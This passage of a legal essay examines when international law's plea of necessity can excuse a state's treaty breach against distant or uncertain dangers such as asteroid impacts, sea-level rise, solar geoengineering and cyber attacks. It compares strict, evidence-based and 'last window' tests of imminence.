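Precaution also does not change who has to prove the peril. Nagy reports that in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on a shared river, the Court remarked in passing that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. The case was about environmental duties, not necessity, but the point applies at least as strongly to a state that has broken an obligation and wants to be excused. If the burden were reversed, Hungary could have stopped work and required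 Czechoslovakia to prove that the dams were safe, which might have been impossible for any project of that size.

*Pulp Mills* does help a worried state in another way. The Court held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. A state that fears such a project can demand the assessment. If its neighbour refuses, it can complain of that breach instead of having to excuse one of its own. If the assessment confirms the danger, it may also provide the evidence needed for a later plea of necessity.

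An emergency claim can also work against precaution. Costa Rica built a road beside the San Juan River without a proper environmental assessment, and argued that Nicaragua's military activities had created an emergency. In 2015 the Court found that there had been no emergency, so it did not have to decide whether a real one would have removed the duty to assess. A looser standard for emergencies would not always favour the environment, because governments could use it to avoid the studies that precaution requires.

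The precautionary principle faces a more basic obstacle when the harm is distant, because it applies where certainty is missing, while the sentence on long-term peril requires the harm to be certain and inevitable. A state cannot meet that requirement by showing that it had good reason to take precautions. It would have to persuade a tribunal that a distant peril can qualify in some other way, or show, as Russia tried to, that the event setting the harm in motion was about to happen.

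A state pleading necessity would also have to explain why it did not seek a temporary order from a court or tribunal, if one had jurisdiction. Australia and New Zealand sought such an order in 1999 in their dispute with Japan over southern bluefin tuna. Before it was certain what would happen to the fish, the law of the sea tribunal told all three countries to act with "prudence and caution" and to take effective measures to prevent serious harm to the stock.

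## Which distant dangers could meet the standard?

Precaution does not relax the requirement of a grave and imminent peril, so a government worried about a distant disaster still has to prove that the danger meets it. This is easier for some dangers than for others. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's path decades ahead, while the harm from rising seas depends partly on future emissions. A government that cools the planet to escape warming may also create a new danger.

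### An asteroid on a computed collision course

A state that deflected an asteroid by ramming it with a spacecraft would not normally need the plea of necessity, because no treaty specifically forbids this. A state that used a nuclear explosion instead might need the plea, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans all nuclear explosions in outer space, whatever their purpose, and the Outer Space Treaty bars states from stationing nuclear weapons there.

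The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is a UN-endorsed forum in which space agencies prepare for asteroid threats. In a summary of its legal working group's report, SMPAG (2021) accepted that necessity might excuse a nuclear mission, but only if the threat of impact is "clearly and objectively established" and the mission meets the usual conditions on alternatives and other states' interests. The working group's experts gave their own views, not those of their governments, and called several of their points tentative.

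Their phrase combines two expressions from the International Law Commission's commentary, "objectively established" and "clearly established". The summary does not specify how probable the impact must be or how soon it must come. Green (2018), in *Planetary Defense*, applies the Court's sentence on long-term peril to the question of timing and concludes that an asteroid months or even years away could be imminent, depending on how confident scientists are that it will hit and cause serious harm. Most earlier writers had relied on self-defence, but Green prefers necessity because self-defence is a response to an armed attack, and an asteroid strike is not one.

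Space agencies rehearse such emergencies with fictional asteroids. In one exercise, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies put the chance that an object called 2024 PDC25 would hit the Earth in April 2041 at 1.6 per cent, with about 16.5 years' warning. A fictional spacecraft then flew past it. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which connects observatories and issues the official warnings, published the next notice in the exercise, *Updated potential for impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*. It is dated April 2028 and raises the probability to 100 per cent. The asteroid, about 150 metres across, would strike somewhere in a zone crossing Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

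The impact is probably the clearest case of a peril that is distant but certain and inevitable. In the notation used earlier, p is practically 1, so the danger qualifies on both the strict and the evidence-based readings. It would still qualify on both if the calculation put the impact in 2061.

A nuclear explosion must also be the only way to stop the asteroid, and the long warning makes this condition harder to meet. With thirteen years, states could build spacecraft to ram the asteroid. They could also ask the UN Security Council to authorise a nuclear mission, though any of the five permanent members could veto this.

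A state might also leave the treaties lawfully. The Test Ban Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, and the Outer Space Treaty allows withdrawal on a year's notice without requiring a reason. Green worries that these notice periods could delay a response until it is too late, and that withdrawal by nuclear powers would damage both treaties. These are good reasons to dislike withdrawal, but a state with thirteen years' warning could hardly claim that it had no time to withdraw. Withdrawal would not release the state from a customary ban on nuclear explosions in space, if one exists.

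The plea is therefore stronger for an asteroid that astronomers discover ten months before impact than for one they discover thirty years before, even if both are certain to hit. The more distant impact can still count as imminent under the Court's wording, but the state has more time to find a lawful solution.

A nuclear mission could also shift the impact from one country to another. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must compensate for damage the craft causes on the ground, even if the state took every reasonable precaution. The working group thought this rule would ordinarily cover damage from a diverted asteroid. Paying compensation would not make a plea of necessity succeed if the state had knowingly exposed another country to a disaster.

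### What could a state have pleaded on 18 February 2025?

Asteroid impacts can rarely be forecast with certainty. Astronomers in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it had a small chance of striking the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local area. NASA's estimate of the probability of impact reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). The next day, new observations reduced the estimate to 1.5 per cent.

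The estimated probability kept falling, and according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), observations up to 23 February brought it down to 0.004 per cent, or about one in 26,000. NASA (2026) confirmed in March 2026 that the asteroid posed no significant risk to the Earth in 2032 or through the next century, and ruled out a collision with the Moon.

On the day of the highest estimate, a state could have proved its risk unusually well, because the experts agreed so closely. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent, so the two agencies' figures gave a p(low) of 2.8 per cent and a p(high) of 3.1 per cent. But the same evidence also showed that the asteroid would very probably miss.

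The plea would clearly have failed on the strict reading. It would almost certainly have failed on the evidence-based reading too, because a chance of about one in 32 does not go "far beyond" possibility in any ordinary sense. The state could have argued that its exposure to the risk was the peril, but it would still have had to explain why a 3 per cent chance was enough. Only the looser wording that Crawford considered and rejected would have helped, since nobody could reasonably have ruled out an impact that day.

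Any single state would have had a still weaker case. The 3.1 per cent was the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth, and an asteroid of this size would have devastated only one area, possibly in the ocean. A government pleading its own essential interest would have had to rely on the much lower probability of serious harm to its own territory. A government acting for the international community could have relied on the full 3.1 per cent, but little state practice supports such a plea.

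ESA explains that impact probabilities often rise before they drop to zero. Suppose astronomers have narrowed an asteroid's position on the day of possible impact to 100 equally likely segments of its path, and the Earth fills three of them. The chance of impact is 3 per cent. If new observations rule out 50 of the empty segments, the chance rises to 6 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. If later observations rule out the segments that the Earth fills, the chance falls to zero.

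A government should not treat such a rise as proof that the danger is getting worse. It also should not discount the current figure because most alarms end without an impact, since a sound calculation already accounts for that. Of a hundred asteroids with a properly calculated 3 per cent chance of impact, about three will hit.

The uncertainty also came from what astronomers did not know about the orbit, and more observations could reduce it, as drilling could for the lake in the earlier example. The asteroid would remain visible until early April 2025, then become too faint for normal observation until about June 2028. A state that broke a treaty on 18 February would have acted with several weeks of observations still to come, and the next night's data halved the estimated risk.

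A state could also have achieved little by breaching a treaty that day. Green thinks necessity probably cannot excuse preparations such as testing or stationing a nuclear device in space before anyone has identified an asteroid on a collision course. A state could lawfully have paid for telescope time, designed a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid, or planned an evacuation.

The space agencies kept to steps of this kind. IAWN issues a warning when the chance of impact exceeds 1 per cent and the object is more than about 10 metres across. SMPAG, the planning group, becomes active above 1 per cent and 50 metres. On 31 January, with the probability at 1.3 per cent, the group concluded that it was too early for immediate action, and on 5 February, at 1.6 per cent, that it was premature to recommend specific missions. Governments and space agencies therefore treated a 1 per cent chance as enough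 reason to share information and start talking, but not to launch a mission.

It is less clear what would have happened if the threat had persisted. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) complains that the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan" instead of clear lines of responsibility. If the agencies had still lacked an agreed plan years later, a state might have argued more plausibly that co-operation had failed. This would have helped the state show that it had no alternative, but would not have made the impact any more likely.

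Waiting until 2028 could also have meant missing the best opportunities to inspect the asteroid. When it still had a chance of hitting the Moon, Barbee (2025) examined possible missions and found that these opportunities required a launch in late 2028. That left about three years to develop a spacecraft, and deflection already appeared impractical.

The answer is more open for probabilities between 3 per cent and certainty. CNEOS's *The 2027 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario Epoch 1* describes a fictional asteroid with a 19 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in July 2038. Its possible impact points stretch from the Pacific across North America to the Mediterranean. Anne-Sophie Martin's *Reacting to Near-Earth Object Impact* suggests that states may be justified in acting if an impact is "more than likely". If that means a probability above 50 per cent, the test is much looser than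 the strict reading but still excludes this asteroid. Martin adds that new information can remove the justification, so a state that launched a mission at 60 per cent might have to call it off if the probability fell sharply after launch.

### Which part of sea-level rise is inevitable?

Rising seas are almost the reverse of 2024 YR4, because the hazard is certain but the harm to a particular country may not be. Ocean water expands as it warms, and ice sheets take a very long time to melt, so the sea keeps rising long after the air has warmed. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, quotes a headline finding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that many changes caused by past and future emissions, including changes in global sea level, are "irreversible for centuries to millennia".

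Some sea level rise would occur even if emissions stopped. *Key Cryosphere Messages from the IPCC AR6 Synthesis Report*, a summary by the ice and snow group ICCI, reports that today's temperatures already commit the world to several centuries to millennia of rising seas. Shipping Telegraph's *Sea level to rise even after net zero emissions are reached* reports the same conclusion from a United Nations brief covering the small island states of the Pacific. But RealClimate writes that decisions over the next couple of decades will determine how fast and how far the sea rises for millennia.

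On this basis, low-lying states seem to face an inevitable peril, and they could cite strong evidence, since the Court relied on the IPCC's reports in its 2025 climate opinion. But a state must also prove that the harm would be grave, and proof that the sea will rise does not show how much damage it will do. Judge Herczegh's argument about Budapest's wells also left the extent of the damage unproven.

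To connect the two, let C(T) be the rise that past emissions will have caused by year T, and F(T) the additional rise from future emissions. Let h be the rise at which a particular country suffers grave harm if it takes no protective step. The harm is inevitable by year T if

C(T) ≥ h.

It depends on future emissions if

C(T) < h ≤ C(T) + F(T).

A hypothetical atoll will lose its only fresh groundwater once the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. Past emissions alone would raise the sea by 40 centimetres by 2100 and 90 centimetres by 2300, and future emissions could add 30 centimetres by 2100. These figures are invented, not IPCC projections. The atoll would lose its water in either case, but it would happen this century if emissions continue and between 2100 and 2300 if they stop.

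The loss of this water would qualify under the Court's sentence on long-term peril, even on the strict reading, because the Court did not require a date. But if the atoll would be in serious trouble only after the sea rose two metres, past emissions would not make the harm inevitable by 2300. The state would have to rely on choices that other countries have not yet made, which was also Hungary's difficulty at Nagymaros.

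Treating all future emissions as merely possible would still be too strict. No government expects the world to stop burning fossil fuels immediately, so some of the additional rise is practically certain too. On the evidence-based reading, a tribunal could go further and accept harm that follows under most realistic emissions paths, if the state showed how it worked out the probability of those paths.

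Extreme projections are harder to use in a plea of necessity. RealClimate notes that a 2017 United States assessment included a "high" scenario of 2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 and an "extreme" one of 2.5 metres. People building a harbour or a power station want to know about such scenarios even if they have only a few per cent chance of happening. But the scenarios have the same weakness as the estimate for 2024 YR4, because a government could show that ignoring them would be reckless without showing that they were likely.

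Even where the peril is well established, the breach must protect the state. Suppose the atoll broke a trade agreement to punish a large polluter. This would barely affect the global sea level, and it would not reduce the rise that past emissions have already made unavoidable. In the earlier notation, P(H | breach, E) would be about the same as p, so the plea would fail.

A breach that protected the atoll's people from the effects of the rise would have a better chance. For example, the government might take sand for a sea wall from a reef protected by a treaty with its neighbour, after the neighbour had refused consent and when no other sand was available. If the water supply would not fail for another 150 years, a tribunal would ask why the government could not keep negotiating. The claim would be much stronger if the wall took ten years to build and salt was already reaching the wells.

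### Could a state plead necessity for cooling the planet?

A state might instead try to reduce the warming itself through stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering. It would release reflective particles, such as sulphates, high in the atmosphere to send some sunlight back into space. The effects would extend beyond the state's borders.

The state would probably first deny that it had broken any obligation. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, argue that existing international law would only weakly constrain a country that acted alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Climate Interventions FAQ* says that states' current obligations do not prohibit unilateral deployment, but that a state could be responsible if it failed to comply with them. The plea of necessity would matter if, for example, the particles reduced the monsoon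 in a neighbouring country and a tribunal found that the state had not taken proper care to prevent this.

Martin and Moore worry about unilateral geoengineering, but a government could use much of their account to defend it. They describe heat-related harms as increasingly harsh and unevenly spread, and the world as unable to respond collectively. They also consider aerosol injection effective, technically feasible and affordable for many states. The government could therefore argue that the peril was real, that co-operation had failed, and that the breach would help.

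The argument about the peril is fairly good. A hot country with years of records on deaths and failed harvests could show that some grave harm was already happening and would almost certainly continue, which could be enough on either reading. Its case would be weaker if it relied on an abrupt change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. ICCI reports that higher temperatures make crossing such thresholds more likely, but that does not make it certain, and on the evidence-based reading the state would need to show how likely the collapse was.

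Whether the particles would avert the harm is disputed. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICJ's caution regarding precaution* doubts that solar geoengineering is feasible or scientifically credible. It also cites the IPCC's high confidence that such methods carry risks, including disrupted weather patterns and added pressure on food supplies and biodiversity. A state that relied on the IPCC to prove the danger of warming could hardly ask a tribunal to ignore the IPCC's findings on these risks.

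These side effects could defeat the plea even if the cooling worked, because they could harm other states. Cooling that spared one country a heatwave could make the monsoon fail and ruin another country's harvest. Supporters could answer that unchecked warming would harm the affected countries more, and if they could prove it, the tribunal would have to weigh the two harms against each other.

Reichwein (2015), writing on state responsibility for aerosol injection, notes that it is hard to trade one risk against another under large uncertainties. In an ordinary claim, this uncertainty protects the state that released the particles, because its neighbour may be unable to prove that they caused a drought. But if that state pleaded necessity, the uncertainty would count against it, because it would have to justify its own conduct.

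The most serious new danger would come from ending the releases suddenly. Greenhouse gases would continue to trap heat while the particles masked their effect, so the masked warming would arrive very quickly once the releases stopped. Scientists call this termination shock. If the particles were masking one degree of warming that had built up over forty years, people, crops and wildlife might face most of it within a few years. Strzelecki (2024) warns that the releases might therefore have to continue for centuries.

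Aerosol injection fits badly with a plea of necessity, which is supposed to be temporary. Once Britain had finished bombing the *Torrey Canyon*, it had no further conduct to excuse. A state that injected aerosols might find, ten years later, that the safest course was to keep breaching its obligation. If it then pleaded necessity because stopping would be catastrophic, its neighbours could reply that it had created that peril itself, and a state that has contributed substantially to the peril cannot rely on the plea.

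A careful government could reduce this problem by planning to phase the particles out slowly and arranging for other countries to take over if it could not continue. But a slow phase-out avoids the hidden warming only if greenhouse gas levels have fallen enough in the meantime, which no single state can guarantee. An arrangement with other countries would require the co-operation that the government claimed was impossible.

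### The three dangers compared

The two readings give different answers mainly where a danger is likely but not certain. The table assumes that the state acts on the best evidence available at the time.

| Danger | Strict reading | Evidence-based reading | What else could decide the plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid with a 100 per cent computed chance of impact, decades away | Peril established | Peril established | Time to use lawful methods or leave the treaties |
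| 2024 YR4 on 18 February 2025, at about 3 per cent | Fails | Almost certainly fails | More observations were due within days |
| Grave harm from sea-level rise that past emissions have already caused or made unavoidable | Peril established, even if the date is uncertain | Peril established | Whether the breach protects people from the water |
| Grave harm that occurs only if future emissions raise the sea further | Fails unless those emissions are practically certain | Possible if the harm is likely on realistic emissions paths | A small state's breach will hardly change global emissions |
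| Severe heat that a state tries to reduce with stratospheric particles | Established for harm that is practically certain to continue | Established for well-documented harm, and possibly for likely future harm | Damage to other states and the danger of stopping |

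## Should the test be looser when waiting for proof may be fatal?

A government that acts only on dangers it can prove will sometimes act too late. When the feared loss is very large, a simple calculation of expected loss seems to favour a looser test, but the case is less persuasive after accounting for who would be harmed by a false alarm and how many governments could raise one.

### When the odds favour acting

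Suppose a cattle disease may have broken out in a neighbouring country, and a treaty obliges the government to let that country's cattle in for the autumn market. Closing the border would cost 10 million euros, and an epidemic would cost 1,000 million.

Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent. As before, p is the probability of the harm if the state does nothing. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while closing the border costs C whether or not the cattle are sick. Acting is therefore cheaper on average if

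p > C / L.

Here C / L is 10 / 1,000, so the government should close the border if the chance of an epidemic exceeds 1 per cent. If closing the border would only halve that chance, the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

These figures are far below the certainty the strict reading requires. A threshold of 95 per cent would make sense in this example only if closing the border cost 950 million euros, almost as much as the epidemic. When the asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent, it would have passed a 1 per cent test, but a plea of necessity would almost certainly have failed.

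### The value and the danger of waiting

Even when the threshold is low, the government should sometimes wait for more evidence. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 10 per cent, and a laboratory test will show for certain in two weeks whether the cattle are infected. If the market is three weeks away, the government should wait. It will then need to close the border only if the test is positive, which reduces the expected cost from 10 million euros to 1 million.

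If the market opens tomorrow, infected animals will mix with local herds before the result arrives, and closing the border afterwards will achieve nothing. In that case, waiting has an expected cost of 100 million. The government will have much better evidence in two weeks, but it will be too late to act on it.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Let s be the chance that closing the border will still work when the result arrives. The expected cost of waiting, in millions, is

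0.1 × [10s + 1,000(1 − s)] = 100 − 99s.

This is less than the 10 million cost of acting now only if s is above about 91 per cent, so even a one-in-ten chance of being too late makes acting now the better choice.

The best argument for changing the test is that a state may lose the means of preventing harm while it waits for evidence, a risk Hungary also faced in part. The Court asked how certain and how near the harm was, but the answers do not establish when the state will lose its last chance to prevent it. The "only way" condition partly covers this, because a state that can safely wait has an alternative to breach. But if a plea does not meet the imminence requirement, the whole plea fails, however urgently the state needed to act.

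### Who pays for a false alarm?

The sum above includes everyone's costs, but the neighbour's farmers would suffer most from a closed border. If they bear 9 million of the 10 million euros, the government's own cost is only 1 million. A government that ignored its neighbour's losses would close the border at a probability of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the proper threshold.

A duty to pay full compensation would correct this, because the government would have to count the farmers' losses as its own. Article 27 leaves compensation open, so a supporter of a looser test could propose letting states act on weaker proof if they pay for the damage. That might work well for unsold cattle, but it would work badly if the measure killed people or wiped out a species, or if the invoking state could not afford to pay.

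The invoking state can reply that the harm it fears may be just as impossible to compensate. Dill discusses the extreme case, an armed threat to a state's existence, in *Threats to State Survival as Emergencies in International Law*. She quotes a judge of the International Court of Justice who thought that international law was "not entitled to demand the self-abandonment, the suicide" of a state. But Dill points out that domestic law sometimes requires individuals to give up their lives. A person may not kill 50 innocent bystanders, even if that is the only way to save herself. In a plea of necessity, the affected state is often an innocent bystander too. This is a good reason to keep the separate rule against seriously impairing its essential interests, even if the test of peril is loosened.

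The expected-value threshold is also easy to manipulate, because the government could reduce the evidence it needs by claiming a greater harm. If it claimed that the cattle disease might spread to people and cost a trillion euros, the threshold would fall to 0.001 per cent. No laboratory could reliably distinguish a probability that small from zero.

While the International Law Commission was drafting its articles, the United Kingdom objected that necessity would be open to "very serious abuse", as Lahmann recounts in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (2023). Sloane worries that international law has no reliable equivalent of the legislatures and courts that can keep a "lesser evil" defence under control within a country. He also observes that potentially catastrophic threats have multiplied, including terrorism, nuclear proliferation, financial crises, global warming and pandemics.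 These threats strengthen the case for early action but also give governments more fears to exploit.

A sensible reply is to lower the probability that a state must prove without lowering the quality of evidence required. A tribunal could then accept a 5 per cent risk based on years of measurements but reject one based on a minister's guess. This would exclude many invented fears, but also real dangers that nobody has had time to study.

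### Twenty governments, twenty estimates

Honest governments also make mistakes, and the more governments can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one of them will wrongly see a danger. Suppose 20 states are watching for a danger that does not exist, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it does. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent.

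Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act for everyone, whoever judges the action most favourably decides, so the group acts more often than it should, even if every member is competent and means well. They compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. They recommend a principle of conformity, under which members might pool their evidence first, defer to the group, or at least consider why others who could have acted have not.

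The conditions of necessity already reflect some of this advice. The invoking state is not the sole judge of its plea, and it must try co-operation if that could work. A strict test of peril also helps if governments take notice of it. If it reduced each state's chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 states would fall from 64 to about 18 per cent.

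The figure of 64 per cent depends on the errors being independent, but governments often read the same reports and use the same models. If all 20 relied on one faulty satellite, the chance of any false alarm might be only 5 per cent, but a false alarm would lead all 20 to act together. The average number of false alarms is one either way. Shared errors would be worse than independent ones if the damage grew faster than the number of states acting, as it might if 20 countries banned grain exports in the same week.

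Supporters of a looser test can use the same reasoning. If the danger is real and each of the 20 states has an even chance of recognising it, at least one almost certainly will, whereas a rule that required most of them to agree could leave the danger unmet. Whether acting needlessly is worse than failing to act depends largely on the harm the measure itself would do. Closing a border needlessly costs money, but the border can reopen. A government that needlessly starts releasing particles into the stratosphere could disrupt rainfall in several countries and might find it dangerous to stop. The case for loosening the test is therefore much stronger for local and reversible measures.

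A strict test may not restrain a frightened government. Dill summarises the view of realist scholars of international relations, who expect states to break their agreements when their existence is at stake. If they are right, the test mainly determines who is responsible afterwards, and a strict test would lead to fewer deaths than the cattle example implies. But it would also favour governments that ignore the law over those that obey it by waiting for proof.

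### The last window of opportunity

Some lawyers would measure imminence by the time left to prevent the harm instead of the time left before it occurs. They take this idea from the debate on self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun. The main text to apply it to necessity is Tallinn Manual 2.0, which sets out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Two groups of experts drafted its 154 rules and commentary (Schmitt 2017). The manual does not bind states.

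In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (2017), Schaller reports that under the commentary on Rule 26, which covers necessity, a peril is always imminent when the "window of opportunity" to act is about to close. In self-defence, the corresponding question is whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself effectively once the attack started. That window may close just before the attack or long before it.

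This approach differs sharply from the American position in the *Caroline* dispute. Lawyers usually cite the dispute as a case of self-defence, but the Commission thinks it really involved necessity, at a time when the law on force was very different. Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation", whereas a government that identifies its last chance to prevent the harm years in advance has plenty of time to deliberate.

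Still, both tests depend on what the state would have lost by waiting. In his letter of April 1841, Webster required Britain to show that its forces could not have waited for daylight and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Unlike the last-window test, Webster's test also required the danger itself to be instant. When the two governments settled the matter in 1842, the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted that such a necessity could suspend a state's territorial rights only "for the shortest possible period". The last-window test does not by itself limit how long an early measure may continue.

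Under the last-window test, the decisive date for the cattle disease would be the opening of the market, even if the epidemic took a year to spread. For distant harms in general, the test would replace the Court's requirement of certainty with a requirement that the harm be very likely and that the state have no later chance to prevent it. Schmitt, who co-edited the manual, says the self-defence version requires a very high reasonable expectation of attack and the exhaustion of other remedies. On that description, the test accounts for the danger of waiting but does not adopt the expected-value threshold, so it would not help a government that relied on a 1 per cent chance.

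Foster has proposed something similar for environmental necessity. She would treat a peril as imminent once a state could reasonably conclude, from all the available science, that it must take preventive action. The reason, Schaller notes, is that ecological damage can become irreversible years or decades before it is visible.

A government could abuse a looser test by choosing its own last window for action. It could ignore its neighbour's proposals until no time remained to negotiate and then claim that it had to act. It could also call a convenient moment the last one, since few outsiders would know what it could still do later. Sloane lists preventive war among the doctrines that people have tried to justify by necessity. Although necessity cannot excuse the use of force, a government could use the same reasoning to seize foreign property or block exports years before any harm.

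Schaller thinks that the last-window test makes the plea particularly prone to abuse, and he doubts that it reflects customary law on necessity. He also points out that acting early makes the other conditions harder to meet. A state will find it more difficult to show that a distant harm is likely and severe, and that breach is the only way to prevent it. This guards against abuse if the dispute reaches a tribunal, but many disputes never do.

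### When is a cyber peril imminent?

Cyber attacks are a useful test of these ideas because a government may have only hours to respond and may not know who is attacking. Lahmann begins his 2023 article with an invented attack on a Norwegian gas pipeline. Operators notice violent changes in pressure that will probably burst the pipe within hours. Specialists trace the cause to malicious software controlled from a server near Moscow, but they cannot tell who owns it. They could destroy the server remotely, but this would probably violate Russia's sovereignty. Norway could plead necessity without proving that the Russian state was behind the attack.

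Imminence is easy to show on these facts because the harm is near and likely. Lahmann, following James Crawford, would also allow the state some room for judgment, since it cannot be completely certain of the outcome.

Dormant code is a harder case. A government that finds foreign software in its power grid may not know whether somebody put it there to spy or to cause a blackout, or whether it needs a further command to do damage. Foster argues for a looser view of imminence when the doubt is scientific than when the harm depends on what a person will do. One could compare the code's unknown purpose to a scientific unknown, but Schaller warns that applying Foster's approach here could seriously increase the risk of escalation. His caution seems right, because the state that planted a spying tool may regard its destruction as an attack.

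The harm may also develop slowly after a sudden start. Schaller's example is an attack on a stock market or banking system. The attack's first effects are immediate, but the gravest danger may be a loss of confidence that later spreads through the financial sector. The Court's statement on long-term peril could cover this if the later harm were certain, but how bank customers will react is harder to predict than how a river will behave.

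Lahmann argues in *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (2020) that the peril from a cyberattack remains imminent while somebody still controls the malicious software remotely, or while the effects of a finished operation continue to threaten an essential interest. He would therefore let a state whose secrets were stolen break into a foreign server to delete them. That is a generous view of imminence, and he acknowledges that thieves can easily copy data, so the deletion may achieve little.

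A mistake can also do much more harm than it first appears. Lahmann gives the example of attackers who hide behind a hospital's server. A government that destroyed the server could shut down systems that keep patients alive. In the expected-value sum, C would then include deaths the government had not known it was risking.

Governments have said little about how much they must prove. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a cyber defence centre's collection of governments' official positions, quotes France's 2019 statement, which requires a "serious and imminent danger" but does not say how likely the harm must be. Under another statement in the collection, a state could plead necessity before assessing the total potential damage. Lahmann lists several other states that accept the plea for cyber emergencies in principle, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These are general statements, not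 defences of particular operations. In 2017, Schaller knew of no state practice showing how governments use the plea after a cyber incident.

Lahmann suggests a safeguard that would leave the standard of proof unchanged. Governments should write emergency plans in advance that begin with steps on their own networks, such as disconnecting machines or repairing faulty software, and allow action on foreign systems only if those steps fail. Governments should also normally notify the state where the attack originates. If a government openly followed such a plan, a tribunal could give it the benefit of the doubt even if experts later found that a milder measure would have worked. This would make judgment in hindsight less unfair, though a government could still write a lax plan.

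Lahmann also observes that most pleas of necessity fail because the breach was not the only way to avert the peril. If he is right, few more would succeed under a looser test of imminence. Paparinskis has suggested that states may eventually accept "reasonable means" instead of the only means. That would change the results far more, but Lahmann doubts it would be wise.

### Emergency powers under human rights law

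Human rights treaties offer a more permissive model. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government depart from many of its obligations during a war or "other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Lawyers call this derogation. The article does not use the word "imminent", but the European Court of Human Rights requires the emergency to be actual or imminent.

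The Court considered what this means in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). After the September 2001 attacks in the United States, Britain gave itself the power to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them. Al-Qaeda had not yet carried out an attack in Britain, and the detainees denied that there was an emergency.

The Court accepted that the British authorities could fear an imminent attack on the evidence they had, because terrorists might strike at any time without warning. A state did not have to "wait for disaster to strike". The Court left governments a wide margin in deciding whether an emergency existed, and noted that all the British judges except Lord Hoffmann had agreed with the government. He accepted that the threat was serious but denied that it endangered the life of the nation.

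The detainees nevertheless won on the main point. The Court found the detention disproportionate because the government had not given itself the same power over British suspects who might be equally dangerous. The Court was therefore lenient about whether an emergency existed but much stricter about how the government responded.

If tribunals judged necessity in this way, the town below the unstable lake would have a good case. The lake has only a 10 per cent chance of bursting within five years, but it could burst any night. A tribunal might accept that the peril was imminent and spend most of its time on how the town responded.

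The comparison is weaker than it looks because Britain's own courts had reviewed the government's claim, and its parliament could repeal the law. A state harmed by another state's breach of a treaty usually has no such protection. Some of the evidence against the detainees was secret, but a British court could examine it in private. A state that invoked necessity but kept its evidence secret would be asking the other state to take the peril on trust.

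Legal theorists have argued that domestic law may give way when a whole community is in danger, because the law cannot outlive the community. Dill also points out that international law, by contrast, would survive the loss of any one state. She concludes that it should not give way to a threatened state if this would endanger the international community. The argument for leniency is stronger when the danger threatens the whole international community, as a large enough asteroid would.

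A model based on derogation would also encourage governments to prolong their emergencies. In *A. and Others* the Court remarked that its case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. Lahmann warns that frequent or prolonged use of exceptional powers gradually makes their use normal, and cites the state of emergency France declared in 2015. Under such a model, a state that wanted to avoid an expensive treaty could maintain its plea for years.

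### The convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon*

States took a narrower approach to oil spills. After Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967, governments realised that supertankers would keep running aground. According to Lahmann, they did not want to rely on the general plea of necessity for a danger likely to recur. In November 1969 they adopted the Intervention Convention, which sets out when a coastal state may act against a damaged ship that threatens it with oil.

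Article I lets a coastal state take necessary measures on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" to its coast from oil. The danger must follow a maritime casualty, such as a collision or stranding, that "may reasonably be expected to result in major harmful consequences". The convention keeps the familiar wording about imminence but makes it easier to apply, because it requires a definite event that other states can check, and major harm need only be reasonably expected, not certain.

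Article V comes close to the expected-value calculation. A state's measures must be proportionate to the damage. To judge this, the state must consider how great and how probable the damage would be without the measures, how likely the measures are to work, and what harm they may cause. But these factors only limit what a state may do once it faces a grave and imminent danger, so they do not let it act on a very small chance of a very large spill.

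Under the convention, the coastal state must also consult other affected states before acting, especially the one whose flag the ship flies, and it may seek advice from independent experts. In cases of extreme urgency, it may act first and notify the other states afterwards. It must pay for damage caused by measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary, and Schaller notes that the convention provides for settling disputes. If the measures were reasonable but the alarm proved false, the ship's owner may still bear the cost.

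If tribunals applied the same model to necessity, a state could act on a reasonable forecast after a visible trigger, but it would have to consult where it could and pay for any excess. A government could still exaggerate the urgency to avoid consultation, or push the danger towards others. In 2002, for example, Spain ordered the damaged tanker *Prestige* away from its coast. The ship later broke up, and its oil polluted the shores of Spain and France.

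States later relaxed the wording for this one danger. As Lahmann notes, the right to intervene also appears in Article 221 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. That article keeps the requirement that major harm be reasonably expected but drops the words "grave and imminent". By then governments had agreed on what kind of accident the right covered, so they had less reason to fear invented emergencies.

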